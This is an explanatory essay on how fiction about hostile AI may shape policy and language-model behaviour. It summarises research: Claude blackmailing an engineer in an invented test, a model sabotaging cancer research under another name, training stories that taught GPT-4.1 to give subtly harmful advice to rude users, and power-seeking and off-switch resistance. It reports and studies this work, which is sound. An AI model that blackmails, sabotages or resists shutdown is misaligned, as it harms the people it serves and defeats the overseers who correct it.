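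Fiction can also make people more comfortable with machines. In another experiment, psychologists showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a film without one. The first group came away with a clearer idea of such robots, which was indirectly linked to more willingness to accept them. The effect of a film probably depends on what its robot does, so science fiction as a whole is unlikely to have a single effect on audiences.

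### A film at Camp David

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful systems to give the government their safety test results. Fortune (2023) reported the same day that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David, where Reagan had watched *WarGames* 40 years earlier. The villain of *Dead Reckoning* is the Entity, a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. It makes the crew see an enemy vessel that isn't there, and the torpedo they fire at it turns back and hits their submarine.

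The source is Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him. He told the Associated Press, "If he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI", the president "saw plenty more to worry about". Reed is a good witness to what Biden watched, but his remark implies that Biden was already concerned, and he did not say that the film changed anything in the order.

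Two days later, another article in Fortune said that the Entity had "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order, and that Tom Cruise's influence now extended to the White House. Its only evidence for this much stronger claim was the same quotation.

The timing also suggests that the film had little influence. The Independent notes that in the months before the order, Biden met his science advisers twice to discuss AI, raised it at two cabinet meetings and questioned technology executives about it. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023, and nine days later the White House announced that it was already preparing an executive order. Drafts of the order from before and after Biden watched the film would be much better evidence. Without them, the strongest reasonable claim is that the film may have made an existing worry more vivid.

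The sequel, *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, opened in May 2025. The Entity seizes the nuclear arsenals of one country after another, and the American president has to decide whether to attack the other countries before it takes the American arsenal too. Unlike Skynet or Colossus, the Entity breaks into the missile systems, so a law against giving AI the power to launch would not stop it. The film came too late to influence Biden's order, which President Trump had revoked in January.

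Researchers also sometimes use stories to influence officials. In one test, Claude threatened to expose an engineer's affair. The engineer and the company were invented, though Claude's behaviour was real. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who said the test was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk before.

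Researchers who want to know how stories affect policy have to ask the people who make it. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and observed them at their events. People may misjudge what influenced them, but interviews with many of them are still better evidence than one aide's remark about one weekend.

### Can a model learn to play the villain?

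Language models learn from text that includes many stories about AI. Given a story about a ship's computer whose crew plans to disconnect it, a model trained on *2001: A Space Odyssey* and its many imitations may well predict that the computer will resist. If a developer then tells the same model that it is an AI assistant, and its input mentions a plan to shut it down, the model might continue that story with itself in the computer's role.

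Self-fulfilling misalignment is the possibility that text about hostile machines makes hostile behaviour a more likely continuation for a model trained on it, and that later training fails to correct this. Some people call it "hyperstition", meaning that writing about something helps bring it about. It could happen even if the model does not admire HAL or want anything.

The best direct test is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four models that differed mainly in the material about AI in their training text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, far fewer than leading commercial systems have. The researchers trained the first model on an ordinary collection of web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, including stories about machines like HAL. For the third and fourth, they supplemented the ordinary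 collection with synthetic documents that made up about 1 percent of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

The researchers then gave each model two groups of questions, each question with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group but not the second, so the second group tested whether the effects would carry over to other situations.

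| What the model read | Bad choices, similar questions | Bad choices, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The results support the hypothesis, but unevenly. Removing discussion of AI reduced the model's bad choices, so something in that discussion probably contributed to them. Adding more bad examples made the model only slightly worse on similar questions and no worse on new ones. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to new questions.

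A model that guessed at random would choose badly half the time. The 45 and 51 percent rates are both close to that, so they may partly reflect guessing by a small model rather than a learned tendency to choose badly. The 9 and 6 percent rates are much harder to explain by chance.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same additional training in conversation and safety, similar to what companies do before releasing a chatbot. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read good examples still chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary one. Even the model that had read bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that its bad habits may have been easier to find and correct in the later training. In further runs, they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, and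 some of the harm lasted.

The experiment has two other important limits. Each version took so much computing time that the researchers could not repeat it to measure how much the results vary by chance. The documents also included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film plots, so the main results can't separate the effect of stories such as *The Terminator* from that of nonfiction.

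### What Anthropic claimed

In May 2026, Anthropic said it believed that its models' blackmail had originally come from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". News headlines were less cautious. *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) introduced this as a cause the company thought it had found. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (Ars Technica, 2026) narrowed the cause from internet text to science fiction, though a technical post by Anthropic's researchers partly justifies this.

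Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues wrote in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. They had considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, but concluded instead that this training had covered ordinary chat and not situations in which Claude uses tools on its own, so Claude fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on.

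One of their experiments supports this fairly well. In a scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude. Safety training had apparently attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and the model lost some of it when playing a different character.

In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many showed a character staying calm in a difficult conversation.

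This is good evidence that stories can improve a model, but much weaker evidence that bad stories caused the original problem. Training on many good examples could correct bad behavior whatever its source. To test the cause directly, Anthropic would have to train a model without stories of hostile AI and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. Tice and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, but they removed nearly all discussion of AI, and their models were too weak for the blackmail test.

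The most efficient remedy used conversations instead of stories. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. A small set of these reduced bad behaviour from 22 percent to the low single digits across three tests. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the public version of the post, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the company's test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time. Anthropic warns that its tests cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in other situations.

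### Stories without any machines

*Story Imprinting*, a September 2026 paper, suggests that human villains in stories can affect a model too. Its researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further training on 6,000 short stories about people helping one another. In 100 of the stories, the helper gives good advice until the other person insults him, then stays friendly but gives subtly harmful advice. The rest are harmless.

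The model learned the habit from the 100 bad stories, which made up less than 2 percent of the total. When a user insulted it in an ordinary conversation, it gave harmful advice 16 percent of the time, but it never did so with polite users. In one conversation, it gave sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then suggested bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to fewer than 1 percent of rude users.

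In another experiment, a different model was trained on stories about a helper who gave good advice about spreadsheets. His body language suggested that he disliked them, though no character ever said so. After training, the model was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

The researchers also found that a model copies characters more often when they resemble it. They gave helpful characters one odd habit, such as talking about bees, and dismissive characters another, such as talking about crows. The ordinary assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' habit. HAL may therefore be a worse influence than the Terminator, because HAL is a polite and capable assistant until it starts killing the crew. Nobody has tested that comparison, and the researchers used thousands of similar stories at the end of training. A few famous films scattered through a vast collection of text might have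 much less effect.

### Objections to blaming fiction

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that models pick up behaviour from characters but doubts that evil AI stories explain the blackmail. The model could have learned it from stories about humans blackmailing each other, and cast itself as an employee about to lose his job. It could also have been following the cues in the scenario, which placed the affair so prominently in the emails that any experienced reader would expect somebody to use it. Or later training could have given the model a weak drive for power. All three explanations fit Anthropic's results.

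A commenter replied that the cause and the best cure are separate questions. If good stories change a model's behaviour even after further training, then the text it was trained on early matters, which makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible. That is fair, but it supports only the general claim that training text matters. *Story Imprinting* strengthens the objection to Anthropic's explanation, because it produced treacherous advice without using any stories about AI.

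The post also argues that a much more capable AI would not need stories to learn to seek power, just as the parcel robot needed none to work out why it should block its off switch. This is a strong argument against relying on better stories as the main protection, but stories could still influence which goals a model has or how it treats people while pursuing them.

The post's final objection is that Anthropic's explanation is convenient for AI companies, because it moves blame from the people who build a system to those who write about its dangers. It also pressures critics to keep quiet. Anthropic's researchers proposed changing the training, and the company did not ask anyone to stop writing. But many people online took its statement as proof that warnings about AI cause the danger.

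Even if fiction were the whole cause, it would be unfair to blame Cameron or Kubrick, who could not have known that companies would train machines on their plots. The companies choose what their models are trained on, and Tice and colleagues' results suggest that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones. Their good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it, which a model can hardly learn from stories in which no machine ever considers doing harm.
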